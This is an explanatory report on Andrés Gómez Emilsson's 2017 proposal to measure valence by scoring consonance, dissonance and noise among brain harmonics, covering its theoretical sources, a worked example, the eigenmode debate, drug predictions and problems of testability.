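# The consonance–dissonance–noise signature: Andrés Gómez Emilsson's proposal for measuring valence from brain activity

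## What is the signature meant to measure, and what does it build on?

The consonance–dissonance–noise signature (CDNS) is a proposed method for estimating how good or bad a person feels from a brain scan. Andrés Gómez Emilsson proposed it in *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), a talk summary on his blog, Qualia Computing. A year and a half later, he co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small non-profit that studies consciousness outside academia. An analyst would break the scanned activity down into the brain's natural harmonics and score how well they go together. Consonance should track pleasure, dissonance should track displeasure, and noise should track feeling flat.

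The proposal combines Michael Johnson's hypothesis that pleasure is a kind of symmetry, Selen Atasoy's method for finding harmonics in a brain's wiring, and a nineteenth-century account of why some notes clash. Any of these could fail independently of the others: Atasoy's harmonics could describe brain activity well even if pleasure has nothing to do with symmetry, and pleasure could be a kind of symmetry that brain harmonics don't reveal.

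### Valence, and why QRI wants a meter for it

In psychology, valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and arousal is how much energy it has. Gómez Emilsson gives an example of each combination: excitement is pleasant and high-energy, serenity is pleasant and low-energy, anxiety is unpleasant and high-energy, and depression is unpleasant and low-energy. In a later talk, *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez Emilsson (2020) estimated that the two dimensions account for about 60% of the variance in what emotion words convey.

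The signature is meant to measure valence, but Gómez Emilsson did not think a single number would be enough. Two emotions can match in both valence and arousal and still differ in what he calls texture. An experience can also be mixed. His example is someone enjoying a concert who needs the bathroom and has just broken up with a boyfriend. He therefore proposed three spectra, for consonance, dissonance and noise, each covering the full range of harmonics from coarse to fine. An experience could then have pleasure in the coarse harmonics and distress in the fine ones, and the signature would record both.

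QRI wants such a measure partly for practical reasons. In *Qualia Research Institute*, a strategy document from his time as its executive director, Zuckerman (2021) complained that people try to reduce suffering without a precise definition of it, and named an accurate "valence meter" as one of the institute's guiding goals. The uses he listed include treating chronic pain and stubborn mental illness, evaluating charities and economic policy with a better measure than the quality-adjusted life year, judging how well animals and people without language are faring, and choosing values for an artificial general intelligence. Gómez Emilsson wrote in 2021 that QRI thinks digital computers cannot be conscious, so the signature is a measure for brains.

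### Symmetry as pleasure

Gómez Emilsson credits the theory behind the signature to Johnson, another QRI co-founder, who set it out in a short book, *Principia Qualia*, in November 2016. The book starts from the assumption that for every conscious experience there is a mathematical object whose structure matches the experience exactly. Johnson calls this qualia formalism ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Gómez Emilsson called it a radical position in *Qualia Formalism in the Water Supply*, his notes on a 2018 conference, published on Qualia Computing. Johnson also assumes that the object has rich internal structure and that valence is a definite quantity, measurable in principle.

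If all that holds, valence, or how pleasant it is to be a system, must correspond to some property of the object that describes the system's experience. In his Symmetry Theory of Valence, Johnson proposes that this property is symmetry. The Qualia Research Institute's wiki entry *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the theory as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system.

Qualia Research Institute's *PrincipiaQualia*, the wiki's summary of the book, describes the main argument for symmetry as one of matching. Valence seems to be a simple, indivisible and important property of an experience as a whole, so the corresponding mathematical property should have the same features, and symmetry does. This narrows the candidates but doesn't single out symmetry, since an object's size or number of dimensions would pass much the same test. Johnson therefore adds other hints, including that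 people enjoy some things, such as music and abstract mathematics, far more than evolution gives them reason to. He takes these cases as clues that the stimulus is acting on whatever pleasure physically is.

In the 2020 talk, Gómez Emilsson pointed out that opioids produce pleasure only when they reach narrow strips of brain tissue, and that calling a region a "pleasure centre" does not explain why its activity feels good. On Johnson's account, activating these regions feels good because they tune the rest of the brain into harmony.

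In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was. A square has eight (four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections), and a rectangle that isn't square has four. Johnson's preferred measure is the number of symmetries an object has, which is the size of its symmetry group. In a 2023 follow-up, written after he had left QRI, he conceded that nobody may be able to calculate it for the foreseeable future. One point out of place is enough to break a symmetry, while every added dimension makes many new ones possible, and he could not say which effect is stronger in something as complex as a mind.

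A more basic obstacle is that nobody has the object. QRI acknowledges on its wiki that the same experience could have endlessly many mathematical descriptions, and that the theory has no definite content until something picks out the right one. QRI expects plausible candidates to agree roughly on how much symmetry there is, but that is only a hope at this stage. Testing the theory on a living person therefore requires a stand-in for the object, and the signature is one. Its three-part form comes from Johnson's book, in which he assigns symmetry to pleasant states, antisymmetry to unpleasant ones and plain asymmetry to neutral ones. He illustrates these with the sounds of a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise, respectively.

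### Harmonics from the brain's wiring

The signature builds on a method that Selen Atasoy, Isaac Donnelly and Joel Pearson published in 2016 without reference to valence. Their paper appeared in *Nature Communications*, which Gómez Emilsson misidentifies as *Nature* in his summary.

They used brain scans of ten people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain data. From each person's magnetic resonance images (MRI), they built a mesh of 20,484 points covering the folded surface of the cortex. They linked each point to its six nearest neighbours on the mesh. For long-range links, they used diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres from the way water moves along them, and joined any two mesh points that lay near opposite ends of a traced fibre. All links counted equally and none had a direction, which is a simplification, because real connections between brain areas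 often differ in the two directions.

The next step turns this network into a set of patterns. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two points share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table that holds, on its diagonal, the number of links each point has. In its simplest form the graph Laplacian is L = D − A. A pattern ψ assigns a number to every point of the cortex, and L converts it into a new pattern that shows, at each point i, how far that point differs from the points j linked to it:

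(L·ψ)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Atasoy's group used a symmetric version that also adjusts for the number of links at each point. The connectome harmonics are the special patterns that L changes only in scale:

L·ψ = λ·ψ

The number λ shows how fine the pattern is. When λ is small, linked points have nearly the same value, so the pattern varies gently over large stretches of cortex. As λ increases, the pattern becomes a finer patchwork, with values flipping between neighbours when λ is large. Sorting the harmonics by λ orders them from coarse to fine. "Frequency" here means fineness in space, since the equation doesn't involve time.

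There are as many harmonics as points, a little over 20,000, and none of them overlaps with any other in the mathematical sense (they are orthogonal). Any pattern of activity a(t) at a moment t is therefore a weighted sum of them:

a(t) = α₁(t)·ψ₁ + α₂(t)·ψ₂ + … + αₙ(t)·ψₙ

The activity a(t) comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen across the brain about once every second or two, and the weights α are calculated from it. In a talk transcribed in Qualia Computing's *Connectome-Specific Harmonic Waves on LSD* (2017), Atasoy compared the procedure to finding the patterns that can form on a vibrating metal plate, which depend on the plate's shape. She solved the same equation for the connectome instead of a plate. Brain activity can then be described by how strongly each harmonic is active, which she called the harmonic's power. She used "energy" for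 a combination of power and frequency.

The 2016 paper gave some reason to think these patterns are more than a convenient way to describe brain activity. Atasoy and her colleagues compared them with seven well-known networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together when a person rests. In all ten people, the default mode network closely resembled a single harmonic, roughly the ninth, counting from the coarsest. The match was better than chance, judged against thousands of versions of the brain with shuffled long-range links. Matching the networks for attention and control required a much broader range of harmonics.

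In a separate part of the paper they simulated waves of excitation and inhibition spreading through the wiring, and found that such waves can organise themselves into the harmonics. In his summary, Gómez Emilsson merges the two parts and describes the harmonics as the product of the simulation. But the equation needs only a wiring diagram and would yield harmonics even for an inactive brain, so it doesn't show whether a living brain actually oscillates in these patterns. His proposal requires such oscillation, because patterns can clash in the way notes do only if something is vibrating.

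### Why some notes clash

The idea of clashing comes from the study of sound. When two pure tones of equal loudness sound together, the result has two equally correct descriptions, as Harrison and Pearce (2019), in *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, explain. With f₁ and f₂ for the two frequencies, f̄ for their average and δ for their difference:

cos(2πf₁t) + cos(2πf₂t) = 2 · cos(2πf̄t) · cos(πδt)

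The left side of the equation describes two separate tones, and the right side describes one tone at their average frequency that swells and fades δ times a second. Listeners hear two tones when the frequencies are far apart and a single pulsing tone when they are close together. For example, tones of 440 and 444 hertz sound like one note of 442 hertz that pulses four times a second, an effect called beating. Slow beats are not unpleasant, but at around 20 to 30 a second they turn into a harsh buzz, known as roughness.

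In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz built a theory of harmony on this, in which a combination of notes is consonant when it is free of roughness. In *Musical consonance*, a review of the research since then, McBride (2025) reports that Helmholtz placed the worst roughness at 33 beats a second for all notes and admitted that the curve he drew around that figure was somewhat arbitrary. Later work linked roughness to the inner ear, where each sensory cell responds to a limited range of frequencies. Two tones within one such range, called the critical band, are hard to tell apart and so beat against each other. The band is about 100 hertz wide for low notes and 400 to 500 hertz wide at 4,000 hertz. In 1965 Reinier Plomp and Willem Levelt asked listeners to judge pairs of pure tones and found the greatest dissonance when the tones were about a quarter of the critical band apart. Models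 of roughness still rely on their data, though each data point is the median judgement of only about ten people.

Real notes contain many tones at once, so these models score every pair of tones and add up the results. This explains why two piano notes a semitone apart sound sour. Many of their overtones are just far enough apart to produce rough beating, while the overtones of two notes an octave apart coincide.

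Besides roughness, proposed explanations of consonance include harmonicity, the degree to which a group of tones fits a single series of whole-number multiples of one frequency, as the overtones of a voice do, and familiarity, since people come to like the chords their culture uses. Harrison and Pearce reanalysed four earlier experiments with more than 500 listeners, along with the chords in over 100,000 compositions, and concluded that interference (including roughness), harmonicity and familiarity all contribute. McBride thinks the evidence cannot yet separate these explanations, largely because they make such similar predictions about ordinary music. He also suspects that the roughness explanation is circular, since roughness cannot explain why a sound is unpleasant if "rough" simply means "beating fast enough to sound unpleasant".

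Gómez Emilsson sided with Helmholtz, so the signature scores dissonance between harmonics that lie close together and counts the rest as consonance. But he linked music to Johnson's theory because he saw harmony as symmetry over time, which fits harmonicity better than roughness. Tones of 300 and 600 hertz combine into a wave that repeats 300 times a second, so shifting it by one three-hundredth of a second leaves it unchanged. If the upper tone is 710 hertz instead, the wave repeats only ten times a second and loses most of that symmetry. The two tones are still much too far apart to beat, however, so a score based only on roughness would rate both pairs as equally consonant.

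Harrison and Pearce note that beating is much stronger when both tones enter the same ear than when each ear receives one, which suggests that it arises largely from physical interaction in the inner ear. Connectome harmonics do not pass through an inner ear, so the signature needs its own critical band, with a width that research on hearing cannot determine.

### How the pieces met

Gómez Emilsson heard Atasoy present her work on brain harmonics under LSD at the Psychedelic Science 2017 conference. He had been writing about harmonic patterns in psychedelic experience for some time, and Johnson's book had already suggested that drugs might act on something like the brain's acoustics. Atasoy had related particular ranges of harmonics to particular feelings. Gómez Emilsson wondered what the mixture of harmonics might reveal, and whether valence could lie in how the active ones fit together.

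He presented his answer on 7 June 2017 in a talk called "Quantifying Bliss" at Consciousness Hacking. He liked the venue because he could discuss the properties of consciousness there without first arguing over whether it exists. The written summary, which QRI also hosts as Gómez Emilsson's *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), followed on 18 June, the same day as his transcript of Atasoy's talk. He was working on a longer and more precise treatment, but he published the summary first because he reasoned that predictions count for something only if they are public before anyone runs the experiment. Publishing early would let him say either "called it!" or "at least I tried", depending on the results.

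Johnson (2018) took up the idea the next year in *A future for neuroscience*. He urged neuroscientists to drop what they were doing and learn Atasoy's method, and presented the signature as a combination of her work, his own theory and Gómez Emilsson's scoring. He also hoped that harmonics would track feelings closely enough to guide treatment. A clinician could then compare a patient's harmonics with those of a better mood and push the brain towards that mood, or reproduce a drug's effect without the drug.

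Gómez Emilsson discussed the signature again, more briefly, in a talk to the Centre for Psychedelic Research at Imperial College London, published by QRI in December 2020. He spent most of the talk on meditation, music, drugs and orgasm, and near the end presented brain harmonics as one possible test of the Symmetry Theory. He said that electrical recordings from the scalp and the rhythms of heart and breath were other ways to measure the same hidden state.

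## How would the signature be computed from a brain scan?

Gómez Emilsson described the procedure in his 2017 talk but did not specify any of the numbers an analyst would need. The outline is still clear enough to follow step by step and try on a small case.

### The 2017 recipe

The analyst starts with a scan and the harmonics of the person's brain, which come from a map of its wiring. The analyst then finds the mixture of harmonics that best reproduces the scanned activity and notes how strong each one is. Any activity the mixture doesn't reproduce counts as noise. According to the summary on Qualia Computing, the analyst may clean up the harmonics further "when taken as a collective", but Gómez Emilsson did not say how.

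The analyst next computes dissonance by taking the harmonics two at a time and checking whether they lie within a critical band of each other, the range within which two tones interfere. Only pairs within the band add dissonance, and the amount depends on the smaller of the two powers and on how fast the two harmonics would beat. Using the smaller power makes sense by analogy with sound, where a loud tone barely beats against a faint one. Gómez Emilsson expected dissonance to peak at some particular distance between the harmonics, and for the exact curve he pointed to a 2008 paper by Chon on the consonance of musical tones.

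Finally, the analyst subtracts the total dissonance from "all of the interactions that could have existed" and calls the rest consonance. Let pᵢ be the power of harmonic i, fᵢ its frequency, and w a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the gap between two frequencies. With each sum running over all pairs, one way to write the recipe is:

possible interactions: T = Σ min(pᵢ, pⱼ)

dissonance: D = Σ w(|fᵢ − fⱼ|) · min(pᵢ, pⱼ)

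consonance: C = T − D

Gómez Emilsson did not say how to count the possible interactions. Using the smaller power for this count as well is the simplest choice that makes the subtraction work.

The three resulting spectra show how much consonance, dissonance and noise there is at each scale. Gómez Emilsson drew consonance and dissonance as a ring of dots, one for each harmonic, with arrows in cool colours for consonance and warm colours for dissonance. Adding up the arrows of one kind gives the total consonance or dissonance. He also drew a triangle that placed a whole brain state between consonance, dissonance and noise.

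Gómez Emilsson thought a brain might be easier to score than a sound. Hearing involves several stages of processing, and listeners sometimes perceive dissonance between tones that are not in the sound. Brain harmonics would already include the effects of that processing. But researchers who study sound can play two tones, vary the gap in pitch and ask people what they hear, and nobody can yet do the same with two brain harmonics.

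### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration because the talk gives none. Suppose a brain has three active harmonics. A has power 5 and frequency 10, B has power 3 and frequency 10.5, and C has power 2 and frequency 20. The critical band is 2 wide, and dissonance peaks, with a weight of 1, when two frequencies are a quarter of the band, or 0.5, apart.

| Pair | Smaller power | Gap | Weight | Dissonance | Consonance |
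|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | | | 3 | 4 |

To turn the totals into spectra, the analyst has to divide each pair's score between its two members. An equal split gives A and B 1.5 points of dissonance and 1 point of consonance each, and gives C no dissonance and 2 points of consonance.

If B moves to frequency 13, no two harmonics lie within the band, so dissonance falls to 0 and consonance rises to 7. If B moves only to 11, both values depend on the shape of the curve. If the weight falls linearly from the peak to the edge of the band, the gap of 1 has a weight of two-thirds, so dissonance is 2 and consonance is 5.

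In a real brain, B could not simply move to another frequency, because the wiring fixes the frequencies and doesn't change from one mood to the next. The power of each harmonic can change, though. If B's 3 units of power went to C, the brain would have two harmonics of power 5 and a consonance of 5, with no dissonance. In *A future for neuroscience*, Johnson left open whether brains also shift the frequencies, and what the balance is between shifting power and shifting frequencies.

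### What the recipe leaves undefined

Like the tones of 300 and 710 hertz, any two distant harmonics count as consonant, whether or not their frequencies form a simple ratio. A and C, which are an octave apart, score as fully consonant, but so do A and B after B moves to 13, even though the ratio of B to A is then 13 to 10.

Defining consonance as a remainder has other odd effects. A brain with all its power in one harmonic has no pairs, so it would score zero for consonance, even though a single pure wave is as regular as a wave can be. Spreading the power out raises the score. Ten units of power split 5, 3 and 2 allow at most 7 points of consonance, while the same ten spread evenly over ten harmonics allow up to 45. Atasoy's full set of harmonics forms about 210 million pairs. Unless the band is very wide, nearly all of those pairs fall outside it, so consonance could far exceed dissonance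 in almost any state. An analyst would have to correct for these effects before comparing two scans.

The amount of noise depends on how many harmonics the analyst keeps. An analyst who keeps the coarsest 100 will find less noise than one who keeps the coarsest 10 in the same scan, and a full set reproduces any scan exactly, leaving no noise. Qualia Research Institute's *Eigenmodes of Brain Activity*, a wiki entry, acknowledges that a good fit is therefore trivial and that only the number of harmonics needed to achieve it is informative.

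The remainder is not necessarily random either. Because the harmonics do not overlap, the remainder consists entirely of the finer harmonics the analyst left out. The noise spectrum would therefore be empty at every scale the analyst kept, but Gómez Emilsson wanted one that runs from coarse to fine. Distinguishing randomness from weak but orderly activity would take another step, perhaps the optional cleaning he mentioned.

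The three scores also lack a common unit. Noise is an amount of activity, while consonance and dissonance are amounts of interaction, in which the same harmonic is counted again for every partner it has. The talk doesn't explain how to convert between these units, which an analyst would need to do to place a brain state on the triangle.

A deeper difficulty is that connectome harmonics are ordered by spatial frequency, or how fine their patterns are, while beating requires two frequencies in time. Gómez Emilsson proposed comparing harmonics by both kinds of frequency but didn't say how to combine them. On a guitar string, a harmonic with twice as many humps vibrates twice as fast, so the two kinds of frequency rise together. Qualia Research Institute uses this relation to argue that the brain's spatial patterns probably have matching patterns in time, but acknowledges that the main papers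 computed the harmonics from spatial information alone.

Beating is harder to score in a brain than in a string. *Temporally constraining source imaging estimates in an underdetermined neural system with eigenmodes* (2026), a study of how to locate electrical activity in the brain, starts from spatial patterns on the cortex. To find how the strength of each pattern changes over time, it adds a separate equation from a physical model of neural activity. Scoring beating would require a similar equation, so the score would also depend on the model behind it.

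Using spatial frequency instead would not solve the problem. The same study groups the patterns into families of similar wavelength, with 2ℓ + 1 members in family ℓ (three, five, seven and so on). These similarities follow from the anatomy and would be present whatever the person's mood. Family members active together would count as either clashing or almost in unison, depending on the curve's value at very small frequency gaps.

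fMRI also can't capture the timing of fast brain rhythms. A scanner that takes one image a second can reliably detect only rhythms of one cycle every two seconds or slower, while the rhythms recorded by scalp electrodes mostly run from about one cycle a second to several dozen. The scanner also tracks blood flow, which follows electrical activity slowly and smooths it out. Johnson recognised part of this in 2018, when he described the output of Atasoy's method as a time-averaged snapshot. His list of unknowns included how to measure changes over time, whether scalp recordings could replace the scan, and how stable the harmonics would be across repeated measurements of the same brain.

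Even with perfect timing, the analyst would need a critical band for brains, and nobody has measured one. The analyst could try many widths, curves and cut-offs and keep the combination that best matched people's reported feelings, but with so many free choices, a good match would be weak evidence until the same settings also worked on new people.

### Wiring or shape?

The recipe also requires a set of harmonics, and since 2023 neuroscientists have disagreed about which set describes brain activity best. In *Geometric constraints on human brain function* (2023), Pang, Aquino and colleagues solved the same kind of equation as Atasoy, but they used only the shape of the folded cortical surface and left out long-range fibres. They call the results geometric eigenmodes, but this report uses the term "geometric harmonics".

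Pang's group tested the geometric harmonics on scans of 255 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project, at rest and during seven kinds of task. With 10 harmonics, the correlation between rebuilt and real activity was at least 0.38, and with about 100 it reached 0.80. Further harmonics added little. Geometric harmonics were more accurate than connectome harmonics both at rest and during tasks, except that connectome harmonics were slightly more accurate for tasks when fewer than ten were used. Harmonics from an artificial network, in which links became rarer with distance, were almost as accurate as those from the cortex's real shape. The group took the results as support for a theory in which activity travels through the cortex as waves in a continuous sheet, and long-range wiring matters less than most neuroscientists assume.

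In *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the geometric harmonics rebuilt scans more accurately, and from fewer patterns, than connectome harmonics. They then discussed what Pang's group had concluded about geometry, and Pang's group published a reply in October 2023. A general worry about such tests is that if brain maps are smooth, any set of smooth patterns should rebuild them fairly well. Pang's group had found that the geometric harmonics did better than Fourier patterns, the standard waves of signal analysis.

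A direct challenge to the comparison came from Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024), in *Eigenmodes of the brain*, who suspected that Pang's group had compared good geometry with poor wiring. Tracing nerve fibres at such fine resolution is error-prone, and the traced fibres tend to end too often on the crests of the folds. Pang's group had also recorded only whether a link existed, not how strong it was. Mansour's team rebuilt the connectomes for the same people with established corrections. They then averaged accuracy over the number of harmonics used, as the area under a curve:

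| Harmonics from | At rest | During tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pang's connectomes | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Mansour's connectomes | 74.8% | 84.0% |
| Shape of the cortex | 75.5% | 83.1% |

Once Mansour's team had corrected the connectomes, the gap essentially disappeared. Keeping the strength of the links and correcting the bias towards crests made the most difference. Atasoy's 2016 method also counted all links equally, so anyone computing the signature with it would probably be using a weaker set of harmonics than necessary. The corrections also made the connectome harmonics look more like the geometric ones, as expected, since nearby regions tend to have stronger connections. Still, the connectome harmonics captured some variation in activity that the geometric ones missed.

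The dispute remains unsettled. *Structural Eigenmodes of the Brain to Improve the Source Localization of EEG* tested both kinds of harmonics on tracing scalp recordings back to their origin, and reports similar performance on most measures. The geometric harmonics needed fewer patterns to rebuild simulated seizures, even though the simulation used a connectome. Mansour and Pang have also co-authored, with Olsen and colleagues, a comparison that uses each person's own anatomy.

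Geometric harmonics are still used in practice. *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026) uses them as a common set of patterns for fMRI, electrodes on the brain's surface and sensors that track blood oxygen with light. *Beyond networks functional connectivity as eigenmode resonance* describes methods that extract the patterns from recorded activity rather than from anatomy, and some of these methods do so afresh at each moment.

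QRI welcomed Pang's result. In *On Connectome and Geometric Eigenmodes of Brain Activity*, Volpato (2023) preferred the geometric harmonics as more accurate, simpler and easier to compute, since they need only an anatomical image. He saw the success of both kinds as strong evidence for QRI's idea that the brain computes with waves, and mentioned measuring mental health as an application. He also cautioned that Pang's group had worked with one hemisphere at a time and that a shared template of the cortex might miss finer differences between people. QRI went further on its wiki, declaring the "connectome-specific" name obsolete. Mansour's results undercut the argument from accuracy, but the geometric harmonics are still easier to compute.

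The choice of harmonics matters more to the signature than how accurately they rebuild a scan. Two sets can rebuild a scan equally well but assign different powers and frequencies, so a pair of harmonics that clashes in one set may have no counterpart in the other. If the hemispheres are treated separately, most harmonics on the left will have a near-twin on the right, and researchers must choose how to score the two together because the recipe has no rule for it. None of the studies in this dispute tested which set best predicts how people feel.

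### From a clash in the brain to a bad feeling

Even if an analyst settled all of this and could measure dissonance between brain harmonics, it would still take an argument to conclude that the person feels bad. A reader commenting on Johnson's 2018 essay *A future for neuroscience* objected that this step confuses a representation with what it represents. The reader argued that a brain can represent something beautiful without its own activity being beautiful, just as a writer can describe an orange without orange ink. The reader added that harmonics do little to explain the early visual cortex, which neuroscientists understand fairly well, and that brain injuries and stimulation show that many functions are local.

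Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about how the brain works, made a related point in a discussion with Johnson on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected suffering to be part of the calculations a brain uses to guide behaviour. Judging it from brain-wide harmonics seemed to him like judging how well a video game is going from the wavelengths in the console's memory. Even if the two matched, he thought, that would be a coincidence and not an explanation.

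Byrnes also argued that waves and symmetries carry little information, whereas people can tell whether they are suffering from a sore arm, breathlessness or guilt. Johnson answered that a break in symmetry can reveal where the trouble is, much as a spider locates a fly by how it disturbs the web. That may be true of a full map of brain activity, but the signature keeps only the strength of each harmonic, and very different maps can have the same strengths. The objection is weaker if the signature only has to measure valence. Another commenter suggested that how bad something feels might be a single number, separate from what is wrong, and Byrnes agreed.

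Johnson's main defence was that the Symmetry Theory posits an identity between pleasantness and symmetry, and is not a theory of representation. He offered it as an account of how valence is physically implemented, which could be true alongside an account of what the brain computes. Another defender compared valence to a fluid's viscosity, which depends on the fluid's overall structure and is not a message that any one molecule receives.

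If the identity holds, the orange-ink objection does not apply to the theory, because symmetry would be pleasure itself rather than a stand-in for it. But the identity concerns the object that describes an experience, and Johnson stressed that the theory is a metaphysical claim, not one about patterns in the brain. The signature scores patterns in the brain, so to connect it to the theory, QRI has to assume that clashes between harmonics reflect broken symmetry in an object that nobody can yet write down.

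Byrnes raised another objection that applies even if the assumption is right. People who suffer say so and try to make it stop, so the state of the harmonics must somehow affect particular neurons, yet no single neuron has easy access to a brain-wide pattern. Influence in the other direction is just as puzzling, since an injury begins as a specific signal and would have to disturb harmony across the whole brain. Johnson suggested that symmetry might operate at many scales at once, from small circuits to the entire brain, with each scale influencing the next, but he called the interaction between scales far from trivial. Qualia Research Institute accepts on its wiki that if consonance is related to valence, some physical mechanism must produce the associated behaviour.

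## What did it predict, and what has QRI done to test it?

Gómez Emilsson ended his 2017 talk with predictions about drugs and emotions. Researchers could test them with brain scans without first explaining how dissonance between harmonics could be painful.

### Predictions about drugs

The summary on Qualia Computing covers five groups of drugs. "Low" and "high" frequencies here mean coarse and fine harmonics.

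| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics, such as LSD | High at all frequencies | High at all frequencies | Low at all frequencies |
| MDMA (ecstasy) | High at high frequencies | Low at all frequencies | Low at all frequencies |
| Affect-blunting drugs, such as SSRIs | Reduced at all frequencies | Reduced at all frequencies | Increased at some or all frequencies |
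| Opioids, in euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced at all frequencies, especially high ones | Slightly increased at all frequencies |
| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Roughly unchanged | Reduced at all frequencies, especially high ones |

Affect-blunting drugs dull both good and bad feelings. Gómez Emilsson put SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, in this group, along with ibuprofen, aspirin, paracetamol and the supplement agmatine. He expected different antidepressants to lower consonance and dissonance in the same way but to raise different parts of the noise spectrum. In his 2020 talk at Imperial College, where he repeated most of the drug predictions, he compared taking an SSRI to going through life with a white-noise machine running. He cited less intense orgasms, difficulty crying and less enjoyment of music as signs that these drugs cut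 off both ends of the valence scale.

He also expected the signature to vary widely on psychedelics, and the harmonics to be especially strong in people who report being "very high". He didn't claim credit for predicting that psychedelics strengthen the harmonics overall, because Atasoy's group had already found this with LSD.

The predictions for psychedelics and SSRIs are weak tests of the proposal because they could come true even if valence has nothing to do with how harmonics fit together. In the recipe, each pair's score depends on the smaller of the two powers, so doubling the power of every harmonic doubles both consonance and dissonance. A drug that strengthens all the harmonics will therefore raise both scores, and one that weakens them all will lower both. The predicted differences could also disappear if the analyst first rescales every scan to the same total power, which would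 be a reasonable way to compare people.

MDMA and opioids offer a better test, since they should raise consonance in part of the spectrum while keeping dissonance low. The prediction for people who have taken the same psychedelic is an even better test. Those with consonant harmonics should feel good, and those with dissonant ones should report fear, anxiety, nausea or unpleasant bodily sensations. If everyone has taken the same dose, the drug's general effect on brain activity can't easily explain such a difference.

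### Predictions about emotions

Gómez Emilsson predicted that total consonance would be "highly correlated" with pleasure, total dissonance with pain and other bad feelings, and noise with a fog in which nothing feels good or bad. He didn't say how strong a correlation would count as high. Researchers would need to ask about pleasure and displeasure separately, since a person on a psychedelic might score high on both. In 2020 he said that even a very mixed experience comes down to whether the person is having a good time, but he gave no formula for calculating that from the three spectra.

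A more ambitious prediction is that a map of emotions based on their signatures should resemble the maps psychologists draw from people's own descriptions, with similar emotions close together. To make this map, Gómez Emilsson proposed asking people in a scanner how they feel, computing a signature for each moment, and applying multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns a table of differences into a map. Given only the distances between cities, for example, it can recover their layout. He expected a map based on consonance alone to be best at separating pleasant emotions, one based on dissonance alone to be best for unpleasant emotions, and one based on noise alone to be best for neutral ones.

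A match would be hard to get by luck, because many distances would have to come out right at once. But the method needs a rule for measuring how far apart two signatures are, and the talk doesn't give one. Gómez Emilsson's master's thesis, on how people's moods change from day to day, suggests another difficulty. He concluded that much of what emotion words convey, beyond valence and arousal, is where a person's mood is heading. "Relieved" and "hopeful", for instance, suggest that someone is leaving a bad state. A signature computed from a single moment contains no history, so it could separate relief from ordinary contentment only if the earlier distress had left some trace in the harmonics.

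### Can a psychedelic raise entropy and lower noise?

The prediction of low noise on psychedelics seems to conflict with evidence that these drugs raise the brain's entropy, which roughly means its activity becomes more varied and harder to predict. The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris built his "entropic brain" theory around this idea. Gómez Emilsson acknowledged the conflict in 2017 and gave two answers.

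His first answer was that entropy is too crude a measure. Entropy can rise because activity has become more like static or because the brain is producing a richer set of patterns. He wrote that SSRIs and psychedelics do much the same thing when judged by entropy alone. He added that the entropic brain theory is also about criticality, a state balanced between order and disorder.

This is a fair point, because noise in the signature means activity that the harmonics don't account for. Ten units of power spread evenly over ten harmonics have more entropy than ten units in one harmonic, but neither state contains any noise, so entropy could rise while noise fell. But noise also includes activity in any harmonics the analyst leaves out as too fine. If a psychedelic shifts activity towards finer harmonics, as Atasoy's group reported for LSD, some of that activity may be counted as noise, which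 would raise the measured noise.

Gómez Emilsson's second answer was that people on psychedelics sometimes reach intense, highly ordered states that contain almost no information. In 2020 he suggested that the drug first breaks up the brain's usual patterns, and the brain then searches for a new arrangement and settles into a symmetrical one. QRI calls this neural annealing, after heating metal and cooling it slowly so that its structure can reorganise. On this account, entropy could be high early in a trip and noise low later. But the 2017 prediction gives no timing, so a defender could easily explain away a noisy scan as one taken too early.

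### What would count against the idea?

At Imperial, Gómez Emilsson said that finding consonant brain harmonics in very pleasant states would validate the Symmetry Theory of Valence, but that failing to find them would not invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in many other ways. He is right that one failure wouldn't refute the theory. It would still have to lower confidence, at least a little, if a success would have raised it. With T for the theory being true, S for a successful test and F for a failed one:

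P(T) = P(S) · P(T given S) + P(F) · P(T given F)

Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance of being true and the test a 30% chance of success, and a success would raise their confidence in the theory to 50%. A failure must then lower it to about 7%. The less the theory implies about brain harmonics, the less either result should change their confidence.

Johnson made a similar distinction in 2021, treating the Symmetry Theory as the core and the signature as a second layer that he did not expect to be exactly true. But in the post he was defending, he had written that suffering and dissonance in the brain always occur together. That is a claim about the second layer, and a single clear case of suffering without dissonance would refute it.

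When a reader found such claims overconfident, Johnson replied that asserting an identity is good because it usually makes clear what would prove a theory false. That works when researchers can measure both sides of the identity, but here one side is the symmetry of an object that nobody can yet write down. Experiments therefore cannot test the theory's exact claim, and both men were prepared to give up the claim that experiments could test.

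A positive result would be ambiguous too. Johnson suggested that the Symmetry Theory might be false but still useful, if the brain regulates itself by reducing dissonance even though suffering isn't the same thing as dissonance. Pleasant states might then show consonant harmonics in every scan even though the theory was false.

Gómez Emilsson's best answer to this problem is an experiment that intervenes in the brain instead of only observing it. He thinks activating the pleasure centres feels good because they act as long-distance links that bring the whole brain into synchrony. In a large grid of clocks or neurons linked only to their neighbours, synchrony tends to appear in patches or travelling waves. Adding a few random long-distance links shortens the paths across the grid and can synchronise all of it.

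If so, activating the pleasure centres should not feel good when harmony across the brain is blocked, and inducing harmony should feel good even when the pleasure centres are suppressed. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. He expected the same kind of experiment to separate valence from other things that usually accompany it, such as errors in the brain's predictions. If activating the pleasure centres felt just as good with harmony blocked, that would count strongly against QRI's account of them. But researchers would need a way to impose or block brain-wide harmony without changing much else, and an agreed measure to confirm that they had done it.

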